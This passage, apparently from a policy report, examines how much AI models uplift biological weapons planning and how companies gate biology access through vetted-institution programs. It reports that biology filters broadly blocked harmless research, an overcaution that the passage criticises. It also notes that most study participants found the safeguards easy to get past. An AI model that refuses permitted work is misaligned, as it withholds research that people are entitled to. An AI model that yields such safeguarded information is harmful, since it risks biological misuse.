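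This supervision has gaps. The NIH guidelines do not bind every privately funded company. Biosafety committees review experiments but not conversations with a chatbot, so they may never learn of someone who does the dangerous part of a project at a computer.

### How much models help

The first controlled studies found that access to a language model had little effect. In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model, and the viability of their plans did not differ significantly. The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Adding GPT-4 to internet access raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant.

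Later models did better in tests of planning and knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, but the result led Anthropic to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Participants with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information despite the models' safeguards.

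A trial in a real laboratory produced a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

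The laboratory trial is the best evidence that novices still need practical skill. As in the Oxford trial of medical advice, access to a model did not automatically give users its knowledge. But those percentages represent only about nine people who finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The researchers' pooled estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from expert advice.

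The participants used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than current ones. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic's assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere, though the announcement includes no figures.

Outside reviewers suspect that some of Anthropic's tests understate what its models can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, where CB stands for chemical and biological, looks at a test in which people and the model worked on RNA sequences. Anthropic told participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the test. Mythos 5.1 had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's price. The reviewers value the participants' time at roughly $150 to $250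 an hour and estimate that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. With a larger budget, the model might have scored higher. The reviewers also want new automated tests of the steps that actually hold attackers back.

Others think Anthropic overstates the danger. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme* reports some skepticism about the company's statement that it found cases in which its systems could have contributed to biological weapons development.

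There is fairly strong evidence that models help people plan and answer questions, but weak evidence that they help novices carry out the work. The companies' restrictions are precautions against an effect that nobody has demonstrated in a laboratory, so the companies can't show how much harm they are preventing. The restrictions are still defensible given the possible size of the harm.

### OpenAI: conditions for the institution

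In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes how selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company can avoid those safeguards.

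Before it grants access, OpenAI considers the institution's intended use of the models and its biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons or other acute risks and keeps monitoring for abuse. An institution has to ask its OpenAI account representative for an application rather than fill in a public form.

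OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a public form for organizations that want to use the company's main models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must also match the institution's mission, so a university hospital that studies infections would have an easier time than a software company with no history of studying them.

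The approved uses include biomedical and public health research, drug and vaccine development, genomics, laboratory support, biosafety, regulatory work and supervised teaching. They also include "life-sciences diligence," which presumably means examining biotechnology companies for investors. But each customer may use the program only for activities described in its own approved application.

The contract also places duties on the institution:

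- **Reporting channels:** It must have misconduct policies and a way for staff to report concerns, for instance anonymously.
- **Insider-risk controls:** These include regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people with special privileges, and background checks where appropriate.
- **A named overseer:** One person is responsible for responding to insider threats and for actively monitoring how staff use the program.
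- **Notice of misuse:** The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorized access or violation of the terms.

Most of these duties address the risk that an approved employee means harm, which a security key cannot reduce. A named overseer who knows the laboratory might notice that a colleague's requests have nothing to do with their project, which OpenAI could not tell from the requests alone.

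These duties work only if the institution is honest and attentive. The applicant confirms the controls by ticking a box, and the 24-hour reporting deadline has no effect if nobody suspects misuse. An institution that reports its own employee risks losing access, because OpenAI can suspend it without a refund. One that hides misuse breaks the contract, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that violated the terms. A large university has much more to lose from such a claim than a shell company, which has very little.

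### GPT-Rosalind: Discovery and Research

OpenAI keeps its most capable biology models in a separate family. The company's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that they are for work such as studying drug targets, analyzing genetic data and planning experiments, and that they can use scientific databases and software. OpenAI offers them in two tiers.

| | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
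|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments | Frontier biological research |
| Models | Rosalind 5.5 | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organizations |
| Safeguards | Specific to Discovery, with stricter monitoring | Specific to Research, with less strict monitoring |
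| Approval | Review of the organization's application | Further review for organizations that already have Discovery |

The tiers therefore differ in safeguards as well as models. OpenAI decides which tier an organization qualifies for, but its help page does not explain what makes work "frontier" or what evidence an applicant needs. A laboratory that plans experiments could fall into either tier. Anthropic's lists of documents for security firms give applicants much more guidance.

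OpenAI monitors the lower tier more strictly, probably because it trusts Research customers more after their additional review. But a malicious insider could do more damage with Research access, so OpenAI is relying heavily on the institution's own supervision where the model is most dangerous.

Before anyone can use a Rosalind model, a verified member of the organization must apply, and an owner or administrator must separately accept the terms and authorize activation. In workspaces on OpenAI's Enterprise plan, GPT-6 Rosalind Research stays off by default for the first two weeks, and administrators decide which approved users get it. API access requires separate approval. Approval for one university laboratory doesn't cover everyone with an email address at that university.

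All this access is for internal work by authorized staff, and customers may not put the models into a product for outsiders.

University laboratories in the United States can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes some free seats. The principal investigator (the scientist who leads the laboratory) or another designated leader applies and controls who has access. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement, the laboratory must use that instead. The Academic Plan does not include the API, nor does it automatically come with the privacy arrangements in Enterprise contracts. A laboratory that works with patients' data would therefore need to check the plan's terms before using it.

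### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense on May 29, 2026 (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, 2026). Under this program, OpenAI pays for access to GPT-Rosalind and provides support for developers who build defenses against natural or deliberate outbreaks. It also opened the model to selected US government agencies and allied partners with public health or biodefense missions.

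OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several of the first participants. Fourth Eon Biosecurity develops software that checks orders for synthetic DNA and flags dangerous ones, including new designs not on any list. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model can help find treatment candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat.

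For biology research, OpenAI chooses customers partly by whether their projects have a clear public benefit and whether AI can materially improve the speed, quality or scale of their defensive research. These criteria resemble the "criticality" test in the 2025 report on differential access. Beyond granting permission, OpenAI enables many public health groups to use a model they could not otherwise afford or set up.

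The announcement describes only what participants hope to do, so it is not yet evidence that the program has made anyone safer.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In June 2026, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 and planned to lift the filters for only a few biomedical researchers. It narrowed the filters in August, but Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had developed a program with the US government to give access to the biology abilities of Mythos 5.1, and said enrollment would open soon.

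Organizations can now apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* says the program is for verified organizations that do legitimate life sciences research, and that it covers their internal research and development. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the program includes the company's strongest model, released in November.

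The program loosens the biology safeguards but does not remove them. Under Anthropic's June plan, the cybersecurity filters would stay on for biologists, just as the Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology filters on for security teams. Keeping the permissions separate makes sense because a vaccine laboratory doesn't need to write exploits and a bank's security team doesn't need to study viruses.

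Anthropic also keeps approved biologists' data for 30 days, which could concern a drug company whose requests describe compounds it has not yet patented. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 mentions a temporary exception for some cybersecurity customers but none for life scientists.

The program has become more important as Anthropic's cheaper models have improved. Opus 5 answers biology questions without handing them to a weaker model. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it filters similar to Fable's, which send dual-use requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. In a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 82.6% without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organizations only months earlier, had scored 79.1%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%.

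Anthropic also makes Claude cheaper for scientists. Its *Expanding support for scientists* offers a team plan to leaders of laboratories at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can add their own researchers. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. These offers do not by themselves give access to restricted uses in biology.

### Blocked researchers

The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers as soon as Fable launched, when they learned that its filters would reroute questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had promoted Fable as a tool for drug discovery, so many of the intended users could not use it for their main work.

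Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made," according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

Anthropic replied that without such a broad filter, it would have had to keep Fable from everyone for weeks or months. It later narrowed the filter with advice from internal and external experts, but the filter still leaves a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very probably harmless.

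This is a good answer for people outside biology, who got a better model sooner, but it offers less to the biologists whose work was blocked for months as a result. Biologists also bear a small financial cost. When the biology filter on Opus 5.5 stops a request before the model answers, Anthropic still charges for it, even if the request was harmless. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that point. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and applies only where false positives are rarest.

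Fable 5.2's filters make it less useful mainly in a few fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, it scored 74.6% with its filters on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. An astronomer would barely notice the difference between the two models, but a virologist paying the same price for Fable might find it useless.

Institutional approval also leaves out people who have no institution. An independent biologist, or one between jobs, may be as competent as a colleague at a university but has no employer to name an overseer or run a background check. A new biotechnology company can apply, but it may have to set up controls that a large drug maker already has. These problems are harder to avoid than in computer security, because the institution provides some of the safeguards.

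### Institutions outside the United States

OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to Lab Manager's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Rosalind to Accelerate Research and Drug Discovery*. That limit doesn't appear in OpenAI's current rules for companies, but the Academic Plan is still only for US universities. A laboratory in Nairobi or Munich would need a commercial agreement to apply for the model, while one in Boston might get free seats.

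OpenAI mainly offers foreign institutions access through Rosalind Biodefense, which is open to qualified applicants worldwide. This helps a group building an early warning system for epidemics, but not one studying an inherited disease. The company says it will keep refining how it grants access as it talks to partners in the United States and abroad.

Anthropic developed its biology access with the US government, and in September no organization outside the country had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has said it is committed to a safe and scalable path for researchers, but it has not given a date by which foreign laboratories can expect equal treatment. Outbreaks often start in countries with few well-funded laboratories, so making those laboratories wait also disadvantages everyone else.

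Relying on institutions is harder across borders. A US company can look up an American university's biosafety committee and knows which rules the committee follows, but it may have no easy way to judge a committee in another country, even a very good one. Recognizing foreign biosafety authorities would be fairer than excluding the laboratories they oversee, but somebody would first have to establish which authorities are reliable.

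### The company as gatekeeper and competitor

Anthropic now has its own laboratory for physical experiments and reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for the startup Coefficient Bio. In June it said it would do early-stage drug research in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters the company is always balancing faster development of medicines against the risk of misuse.

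Anthropic has a possible conflict of interest, because it decides which outside researchers may use its best biology model while its own staff may be working on the same diseases. Nothing suggests that it has turned away a competitor for that reason, and its stated focus on neglected diseases makes direct competition less likely. But a rejected drug developer would have good reason to want someone else to review the decision.

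### Criteria that do not depend on the customer

Access through institutions covers only models that a company keeps on its own servers. Biologists also use many specialized AI tools, such as programs that predict or design proteins, and can often download them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe assessed such tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They rated each tool by how much its abilities could help with misuse and by how mature and available it was, rather than by who was using it. Most of the tools in their highest risk category were fully open.

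Vetting universities more carefully would not limit access to those tools. A developer could apply the same test to new tools and require approval only for the riskiest, which would spare most researchers an application. The developer would have to do this before releasing the tools.

For tools already in circulation, a later check, on orders for DNA, may be more useful. Someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer still has to obtain the physical DNA, and many laboratories order it from a supplier. Screening of the kind Fourth Eon is developing examines the order, so it can catch a dangerous design whichever model produced it, even if the customer's institution failed to notice. It works only if suppliers use it, and it cannot stop someone who can make the DNA without them.
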